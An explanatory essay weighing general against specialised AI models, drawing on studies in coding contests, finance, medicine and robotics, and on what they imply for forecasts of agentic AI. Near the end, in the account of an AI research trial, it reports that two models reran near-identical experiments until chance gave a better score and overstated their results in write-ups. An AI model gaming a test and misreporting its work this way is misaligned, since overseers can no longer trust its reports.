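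In a first experiment with 3,200 kitchens, the correlation between this estimate and the degree of specialisation was −0.486, meaning that agents tended to specialise less when they could work in parallel. The correlation strengthened to −0.667 in a smaller experiment that kept the size of the kitchen fixed and varied the number of pots, the position of the counters and the recipe. This is good support for the prediction, although even in the second experiment the estimate explains only about 44% of the variation in specialisation.

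When there were more possible situations to learn about, agents tended to specialise even where generalists would have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest this was because learning a smaller part of the job was easier. This is another example of Ngo's distinction between the best solution and the one that training reaches.

*Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (Fontanari, de Oliveira and Campos, 2023) reports simulations in which competing groups of initially identical workers could evolve specialists even when switching tasks carried no penalty. Standard evolutionary methods failed to find the best arrangement because the differences in success between groups were too small, so the researchers had to use a stricter winner-take-all method.

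The kitchen results suggest that copies of a general AI system should work well on jobs that don't depend on one another, such as answering separate customer questions. Dividing the work may be better when all the copies need the same scarce resource. But the experiments included only two agents with equal abilities and did not measure the cost of developing or running different systems.

### Specialists in an artificial market

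In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which language-model agents bid for the right to act. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns.

Suppose an agent pays 2 to start a task and finds a useful company report. A second agent pays it 3 for the next turn, uses the report to answer the question and earns a reward of 5. The first agent makes a profit of 1 even though it didn't give the final answer, and the second makes a profit of 2. All agents also pay rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of wealthy ones.

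The agents started with limited roles. In a test on financial research, each could use only one tool, such as web search or a database of company filings. The full market answered 52.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools.

The team then let a generalist with every tool join the market. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but only one generalist remained for the rest of training. Two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues suggest that the specialists developed more precise rules for their own tasks, while the generalist's instructions became broad and diluted.

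This shows that access to every tool does not guarantee success in a market, but it was one test with one generalist. The result may also depend on the bidding rules. Each new agent bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it is eligible to act, and its bid then stays fixed, unlike most prices in a real market.

The market did not consistently outperform a single agent either. On mathematics problems, the market's best run reached 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but its average was 43.9%. The market's agents could write only short answers, a limit the single agent did not have.

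More importantly, all the agents in each market ran on the same language model, with fixed weights. They differed in their instructions, tools and bids. The experiment therefore compared broad and narrow roles for one general model, and did not test whether a specialised model would beat a general one.

A market full of specialised AI products could depend on a few general models. One company could use the same model as a tax adviser, a programmer and a customer-service agent by giving each copy different instructions and tools. The products would benefit from specialised roles, while the company would pay to train only one model.

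## Which have won so far, general AI models or specialised ones?

The agents in Qi's market all ran on one language model. Companies have also trained separate models for finance, medicine, programming and robots, and researchers have tested many of them against general ones.

The fairest test takes one model, specialises a copy of it and compares the two. Most published comparisons instead set a specialised model against a general one that is newer, larger or both, so a win for the general model may only reflect how much AI improved in the meantime. It also matters whether developers specialise a model by training it further, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and add specialised prompts, tools, data or procedures.

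### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how two of the company's systems did on the 2024 problems. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and designing a procedure for choosing its answers. This procedure generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and submitted up to 50 per problem from the most promising groups. The system scored 213, while choosing 50 submissions at random would have averaged 156.

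A later general model, o3, scored 395.64 with the same number of submissions and a much simpler way of choosing them. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its answers with those of a faster one.

Specialisation raised o1's rating on the contest website CodeForces from 1673 to 2214, and o3 reached 2724 without it. But o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the IOI test also had more recent training data. The results therefore show a newer general model beating a specialised version of an older one, but not how much the same specialisation would have helped o3.

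Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) provide a matched comparison in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They used 22,000 contest problems to specialise two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Nano (30 billion weights) and Ultra (550 billion). They also built GenCorrect, a procedure that submits ten programs per problem, uses the scores to write better ones, and repeats this for five rounds. The table gives points on the IOI 2025 problems.

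| Model | Before specialised training, one attempt | After specialised training, one attempt | After specialised training, with GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Ultra | 273 | 304 | 502 |

Specialised training raised Nano's score above that of the general version of a model 18 times its size. It added only 31 points to Ultra, which started from a higher score and received less of this training. For both models, GenCorrect added more points than the training did, though part of that gain comes simply from having 50 submissions per problem.

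Some general models still did better on a single attempt. GLM 5.2 scored about 396, well above either specialised model. The specialised models were also trained on 1.7 million worked solutions generated by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At IOI 2026, a version of Ultra adapted further for the contest scored 535.4 in an unofficial run under contest time limits, above the best human score of 498.27.

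This kind of success does not require specialised weights. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems by adding a search procedure to gpt-oss-120b, a general model.

### The mathematics olympiad

General models overtook specialised ones in mathematics within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. People first had to translate the problems into that language, and some solutions took up to three days.

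In July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, which met the gold-medal standard. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. This isn't a matched comparison either, because the problems were different and the companies did not publish how much computing power they used. Google DeepMind also gave its model some specialised help by providing a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

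### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) introduced a model with 50 billion weights, trained on both financial and general text, that did better than other models of similar size in its developers' tests. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published results with those of newer general models. On conversational questions about financial reports, BloombergGPT scored 43%, compared with 28% for OPT-66B, an older general model of similar size, and 76% for GPT-4. Specialisation therefore seems to have helped at a given size, but not enough to match GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lead because it is larger.

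Much smaller systems beat GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. A fine-tuned BERT model scored 95 on classifying headlines about commodities, against GPT-4's 86. A simple statistical model scored 82.7 on finding names in financial agreements after training on similar documents, while GPT-4 scored 56.7. The same kind of model scored only 17.2 when its training data came from outside finance, so its success depended on training data that closely matched the documents it was tested on.

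*FIRE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap between general and specialised models. The Chinese finance company Du Xiaoman built its model XuanYuan 4.0 from Seed-OSS-36B, a general model. On 3,000 practical finance questions, XuanYuan averaged 79.1, compared with 77.5 for GPT-5.2 and 76.3 for the general version of Seed-OSS-36B. The general version scored higher than XuanYuan in four of eight sectors, including insurance and securities, although the paper describes XuanYuan as consistently better. XuanYuan's largest lead, 8.5 points, was in financial technology, which is close to the company's own business. Du Xiaoman also helped to write the test and trained the model that graded the open-ended answers.

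Two older finance models scored about 65 on the same questions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) also found that finance models were worse than newer general models at spotting errors in financial documents, and concluded that the base model largely limits what specialised training can achieve.

Specialised tools can make a large difference without changing a model's weights. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 220 investment-research questions and measured what share of experts' criteria their answers met.

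| Model | With web search | With finance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The tools included direct access to company filings and market prices. They more than doubled GPT-5.5's score but didn't improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a model also has to be able to use them well.

Samaya AI, the company behind the test, scored 56.0% with its own finance system. The best general model with the finance tools, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% and cost more than twice as much per question. Samaya's system combines custom models, tools and data, so its lead could come from any of them. Samaya also kept about 4,300 similar questions for internal development, which may have helped it build a system suited to this test.

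### Medicine

Google's MedGemma is a good comparison because it started from a general model, Gemma 3. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 27-billion-weight version scored 86.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while Gemma 3 scored 74.9%. MedGemma had extra computing time to answer, so medical training may not explain the whole gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger general model, scored 93.9%.

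The order was often different for medical images.

| Test | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue slides | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Skin photographs | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |

General models have probably been trained on far more medical text than labelled retina photographs, which would explain why specialised training helped so much more with these images. Skin photographs look more like ordinary pictures, and the larger general model did better on them. MedGemma had trained on part of the data behind three of these tests, but not on the X-ray collection.

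On text tasks, the largest general models usually lead. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above every specialised medical model. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) notes that GPT-4 had reached 90.2% on MedQA with specialised prompting and no medical fine-tuning. But *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that such results don't show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differ in generation and scale of training.

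Studies of finished products disagree. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported that three general models outperformed OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' clinical questions. In part of their test, 12 doctors graded answers to 100 real questions from clinicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. In their study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, and none of the three general models won more comparisons than it lost.

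The NYU study took its real questions from users of a hospital version of ChatGPT, and Feng's took them from users of OpenEvidence. Doctors probably ask each tool the kind of question it answers well, so both results could be right. When Feng and colleagues used questions from OpenAI's HealthBench test instead, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points.

There are other reasons for caution. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng's study, and only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the team had asked for access to the company's system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

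OpenEvidence's advantage may come largely from its sources. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the service, the company has licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals, among others. Its largest lead in Feng's study, 39 points, was in source quality.

### Robots

A general model has outperformed specialised ones at simulated robot control, which until recently seemed a safe area for specialised models because it requires precise movement and little text. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested general models that commanded robot arms directly. The model looked at camera images, wrote and ran code to move the arm, and changed its plan as it went. On 120 simulated tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 85.6% of the time without any robot demonstrations, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on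 the test's public leaderboard.

The team also ran 108 trials with a real robot arm. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of them, and two specialised models succeeded in 49 and 30. The procedure may explain part of the difference, because the general model could recover when the arm's safety system stopped it, while the same kind of stop ended a specialised model's trial.

The general model was much slower. All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl in every trial, but the specialised models took 26 and 30 seconds on average and Claude took 182. It spent 138 of those seconds reasoning while the arm was idle.

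This lead is also very recent. With the same software, the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on only 35.2% of the simulated tasks, below the best specialised models. Ready-made routines for grasping and placing helped weaker models, but the strongest did best without them. OpenAI's hand-built contest procedure similarly became unnecessary.

General training can also be a starting point for specialised robot skills. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the TRI LBM Team compared robot models first trained on many tasks with models trained on only one. In blind, randomised trials, the models first trained on many tasks were more successful and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. However, the initial training requires a lot of data. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that existing multi-task models use at least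 1,000 to 10,000 hours of data, while some single-task models work in new places after as few as 1,000 demonstrations.

Specialists can also help train a generalist. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) trained a separate controller for each of ten objects, then trained a single controller on their successful attempts. That controller succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for one that had learned all ten objects together by trial and error. The specialists outperformed the controller trained on their attempts by 26 percentage points, but they had exact information from the simulator that a real robot would lack.

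### Weather, proteins and driving

Specialised systems still dominate weather forecasting, protein structure prediction, and driverless cars. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) learned from decades of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A driverless car combines data from several kinds of sensor and may have to brake within a fraction of a second.

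All three work mainly with data other than text. Each also does one kind of task that is frequent or valuable enough that it can repay a large development cost, as in the earlier break-even example. Driving systems must also respond within strict time limits.

However, GraphCast and AlphaFold mainly beat older specialised methods, such as physics simulations, rather than general AI models. Their success shows that specialised systems can be excellent, but it is little evidence of how a strong general model would do with similar data. The robot results suggest that specialised systems may keep their advantage in non-text tasks only for a while. They may keep it for longer in tasks that require fast responses, since a car in traffic can't wait two minutes to act, as a robot arm picking up a banana can. A general agent can also use a specialised weather or protein model as a tool.

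### Small models and routing

Small specialised models can be good enough for routine steps. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion weights that sorted patients' requests, such as those for repeat prescriptions. It did better than both a general model with 7 billion weights and a specialised medical one. The researchers point out that the comparison was uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's data. A larger model with the same training might have done as well or better, but it would have cost more to run.

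Specialised training can also make up for some difference in size. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the 27-billion-weight MedGemma beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on medical questions.

Some products use a router to send each request to a suitable model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used one to choose between a fast model and a slower model that reasons at length. Together, the router and the models work like a conditional policy.

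Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests, of which 800 are routine. A large model costs 10 cents per request and a small one costs 1 cent. Sending everything to the large model costs $100, while sending only the difficult requests there costs $28 in total. But if the router sends ten difficult requests to the small model by mistake, and each resulting error costs $10 to fix, the errors cost $100, which is more than routing saves. Routing therefore works best when difficult requests are easy to recognise or mistakes are cheap to fix.

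### When has each kind won?

The next table compares results according to how well the systems were matched.

| Test | Specialised model | General model | How well matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, one attempt | Nano after contest training: 291 | Nano before it: 130 | Same starting model |
| Practical finance questions, 2026 | XuanYuan 4.0: 79.1 | Seed-OSS-36B: 76.3 | Same base model, different later training |
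| Medical exam questions | MedGemma 27B: 86.2% | Gemma 3 27B: 74.9% | Same base model, extra computing time for MedGemma |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi: 213 | o3: 395.64 | General model newer, with more training |
| Finance conversations, 2023 | BloombergGPT: 43% | GPT-4: 76% | General model newer and probably larger |
| Simulated robot tasks, 2026 | Best specialised model: 51.0% | Gemini 4 Argon: 85.6% | Different size, design and training |

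A specialised model beats a general model built on the same base, but usually loses to one that is much newer or larger. Specialised training therefore helps, but in fields that depend on language and reasoning, the next general model has often brought a larger improvement. Developers can specialise the new model too, though the Nemotron results suggest that a stronger model may gain less from specialised training.

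Specialised weights have kept their advantage longest where general training data contain few examples of the task, as with retina photographs, or where answers must be very fast or cheap. A company can keep specialised tools and data more easily than specialised weights, because it can connect them to each new general model.

### What do buyers pay for?

Specialised products can attract many customers even when general models are widely available. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice and that 40% use OpenEvidence, by the company's estimate. Feng and colleagues report that physicians across the US ask it more than a million questions a day.

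These figures don't show that doctors have chosen specialised AI over general AI, because many use both. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. OpenEvidence is also free to verified clinicians because advertising pays for it, so its popularity doesn't show what they would pay for it.

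Revenue is hard to divide between the two kinds of AI. A company that sells a specialised product may pay a general model's developer for every answer, so the same sale can count as a success for both. Measuring how much text models process gives more weight to long tasks, because one long programming task can use as much text as hundreds of short questions.

In the finance test, the cheaper version of Samaya's system met 52.9% of the criteria at $0.93 per question, while Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% at $4.06. If those figures hold outside Samaya's own test, a firm that only needs investment research has no reason to pay extra for Claude's ability to write software. Buyers therefore seem to pay for good results on their own tasks, and a firm has a much better reason to buy a general model if it has hundreds of small, varied tasks or can't predict what it will need.

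## What does this imply for forecasts of agentic AI?

A firm that buys a general model because it can't predict its needs is betting that the model will handle work its developer never trained it to do. Many companies now make this bet with agentic AI, such as language-model agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

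Forecasts of how quickly agents will take on new kinds of work depend on whether competence spreads to new tasks by itself or whether developers have to train it one environment at a time.

### How many environments would developers need?

Suppose work consists of 20,000 kinds of task, roughly the number in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Developers need 20,000 training environments if each covers only one kind of task, but 400 if each covers 50. A developer that builds 1,000 environments a year would take 20 years in the first case and about five months in the second.

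The figure of 400 assumes that no two environments cover the same kind of task. If each covered 50 kinds at random, 400 environments would cover only about 63% of the kinds, and it would take about 1,200 to cover 95%, which is still far fewer than 20,000.

Whether skills transfer between environments also matters for work that doesn't exist yet. If they don't transfer at all, every new program or office procedure requires another training environment. Transfer is probably partial and varies by field, since the experiments on training environments found results ranging from large gains on unfamiliar tasks to losses.

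### What forecasters assume

Some forecasters start from trends in computing power. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford it. She based the first estimate partly on comparisons with the human brain. This method gives a date for broad ability only if suitable training tasks are available by then. If developers also had to build thousands of environments, they could have enough computing power years before the environments were ready.

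Other forecasts extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this length, measured mainly on programming tasks, has been growing about tenfold a year, and takes this to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. That conclusion requires AI to improve as fast at other kinds of work, either because its programming skills transfer or because developers train it on that work too.

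Economic models can assume either that AI competence spreads to new kinds of work or that it stays within a fixed set of tasks. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, makes the share of tasks that AI can automate depend on computing power and better algorithms, so more computation lets AI automate more kinds of work. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from a fixed set of tasks. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks, assumed that automating about 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, and arrived at 4.6% of all tasks. If competence spreads beyond that set, his figure is too low.

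### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks of the same type (0.79).

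Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain most of the variation between models. One sum, whose largest weights are all positive, explains about half of the variation. Another, which explains much less, separates models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this second sum are all versions of Claude.

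The article describes two possible worlds that would produce such a pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer that improves this ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. An invented example shows how the contingent world can also produce a high correlation.

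| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| B, 2024 | 40 | 30 |
| A, 2025 | 50 | 60 |
| B, 2025 | 60 | 50 |
| A, 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| B, 2026 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and law is 0.83, but within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. The overall correlation is high only because both developers improved both skills over time. Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates inflate its own correlations in this way.

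Comparing models from the same period reduces the problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this with four benchmarks. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The drop could mean that developers had started to improve different skills at different rates, but the evidence is weak because the later period includes only four models. The general factor shows that models have become broader, but not whether one improvement caused the rest.

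### Task length outside programming

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, METR's curve is

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software and research tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

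*Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) reports that the longest horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. Forecasters who relied on the trend have tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this already seemed much too conservative by March, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, though, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

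Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to nine benchmarks. For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

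Parallel growth from such different starting points could come from shared ability or from separate work in each field. The driving result is little evidence of whether ability spreads between fields, because Tesla's system is a separate AI that does not inherit what language models learn. The computer-use figures date from March 2025, so the gap may be much smaller now.

The broadest evidence comes from ordinary jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of task from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of answers good enough to use without edits rose from 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in late 2025. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written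 part. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

Task length affected success much less on the workers' tasks than on METR's. The slope β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is about 0.08 for the workers' tasks and typically 0.6 for METR's. When a task was ten times as long, success fell from 60% to about 53%, but with METR's typical slope it would fall to about 17%. This difference makes time horizons hard to compare between fields. An improvement from 60% to 70% is equivalent to handling tasks more than 40 times as long on the workers' curve, but only 1.7 times as long on METR's. METR's 2025 comparison excluded benchmarks where most models had a β below 0.25, because a time horizon means little when the slope is that low.

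The study is good evidence that progress is broad, but it doesn't establish why. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save time, and the models' developers may have trained them on similar work. The workers also judged single written answers, so the study didn't test whether an agent can complete a job that takes many steps.

### Does spending on environments show that skills don't spread?

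Developers are spending heavily to train skills into their models. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that this spending shows how far AI is from learning as people do. Developers were paying an industry of suppliers to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, while people don't need to practice every program they might use before they start work. Patel reasoned that teaching models these skills beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

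This is reasonable evidence about how current models learn, but the choice Patel offers is too stark. Developers can copy a trained skill, so training a model in a common skill beforehand could be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately, even if each copy could. A model might also become a general learner by practicing in many environments. DeepMind's AdA learned to solve new tasks within a few tries only after training on an enormous number of others.

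Heavy spending is also compatible with wide transfer, as Epoch AI points out. Wide transfer can even increase spending. Suppose an environment costs $100,000 and better performance on one kind of task is worth $10,000. The environment isn't worth buying if it improves performance on only one kind, but it is worth $500,000 if it improves performance on 50. Total spending therefore doesn't show which view is right. A developer's spending per new kind of work would be more informative, and wide transfer should make it fall.

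Robotics partly tests Patel's argument. He noted that people quickly learn to operate robot arms by remote control, so a system that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Less than a year later, general models were controlling robot arms better than specialised ones, without any robot demonstrations. Outsiders can't tell what related practice these models had in training, but the result is some of the best evidence so far that competence can spread to a new kind of work.

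### Research as a hard test

AI research combines programming, which computers can check, with choices about what to try and when to give up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published. In the published method, which neither model had seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

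Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable's failed to improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published method in their training data, yet neither fully matched the original. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. The trial covered only one method, so another might have suited the models better.

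In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a broader question and human graders. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

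The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. They then tested them on small or artificial data sets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also spent less than half of their model budget. A repeat of one project with a different model and software produced nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and two papers are a small sample.

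In mathematics, by contrast, AI produced results in 2026 that people had sought for decades. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports. Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains the counterexample. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about the limits of computation, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month.

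These results show that AI can do original work, so the research failures need another explanation, and differences in feedback are a likely one. Tao notes that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. Epoch AI's trial had a numerical score, but each experiment took a lot of computing time and its result depended partly on chance. There is no automatic score for whether a research question is worth asking.

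The failures could simply mean that research is harder than programming. By Hernández-Orallo's measure, a system that fails only the hardest tasks can still be fully general. But METR's November 2026 results weaken this explanation. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its own staff do regularly, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is surely easier for people than proving VP ≠ VNP. Competence at checkable problems seems to have spread only partly to work that requires judgement, which is the best current evidence for the piecemeal view.

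### The easy-path and hard-path hypotheses since 2020

Ngo's hard-path hypothesis holds that few environments lead readily to general intelligence. It has held up badly since 2020 as a reason to expect slow progress. Developers built broad, useful systems by training them on human text and then on tasks such as programming and mathematics. They did not have to recreate group hunting, long childhoods or other conditions that may have shaped human intelligence.

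But Ngo's doubts about training on text alone were partly right, because models could not solve long problems reliably until developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning.

The easy-path hypothesis has less support as a claim about environments in general. Agents that started without human text, such as those in XLand, became general mainly within the worlds their designers had built. The most general systems of 2026 all learned from an enormous amount of human text. General intelligence may be hard to reach from most starting points but much easier to reach for a model that starts from that text.

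The hard-path hypothesis could therefore be true and still have little effect on when general AI arrives. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that already knows a great deal needs a few well-chosen environments or thousands of them to become competent at most work.

### What each view predicts for the next two years

If METR's horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years. The successor to a model with a 16-hour horizon today could then, in late 2028, complete tasks that take people about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. Both views allow for this in programming, but they differ over how much other work would see similar progress.

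| Measurement | If competence spreads | If developers must train it in |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on unusual new benchmarks | High for the best models from the start | Low until developers train for similar tasks |
| Correlations among models released within a few months of each other | Stay high | Fall when developers choose different priorities |
| Gaps between programming and other kinds of work | Narrow without special investment | Narrow mainly where developers invest |
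| Open-ended research | Improves soon after mathematics and programming | Lags until developers find a way to score judgement |
| Environments needed per new kind of work | Fall | Stay about the same |

On the first view, OpenAI's target of a fully automated researcher by March 2028 looks plausible. On the second, agents could do nearly all the programming by then but still depend on people to choose projects and recognise failures. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show whether judgement improves along with programming or remains behind.

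Most of these measurements are weaker because outsiders don't know what a model practised in training. Developers could solve this by training two copies of a model, one with all their environments and one without those for a particular kind of work, such as insurance. Suppose both copies start with 40% success on insurance tasks. If the copy trained with insurance environments reaches 80% and the other reaches 72%, four fifths of the gain came from practice on other work. Repeating this for many kinds of work would show how many kinds each environment covers, and so whether developers need closer to 400 environments or 20,000.
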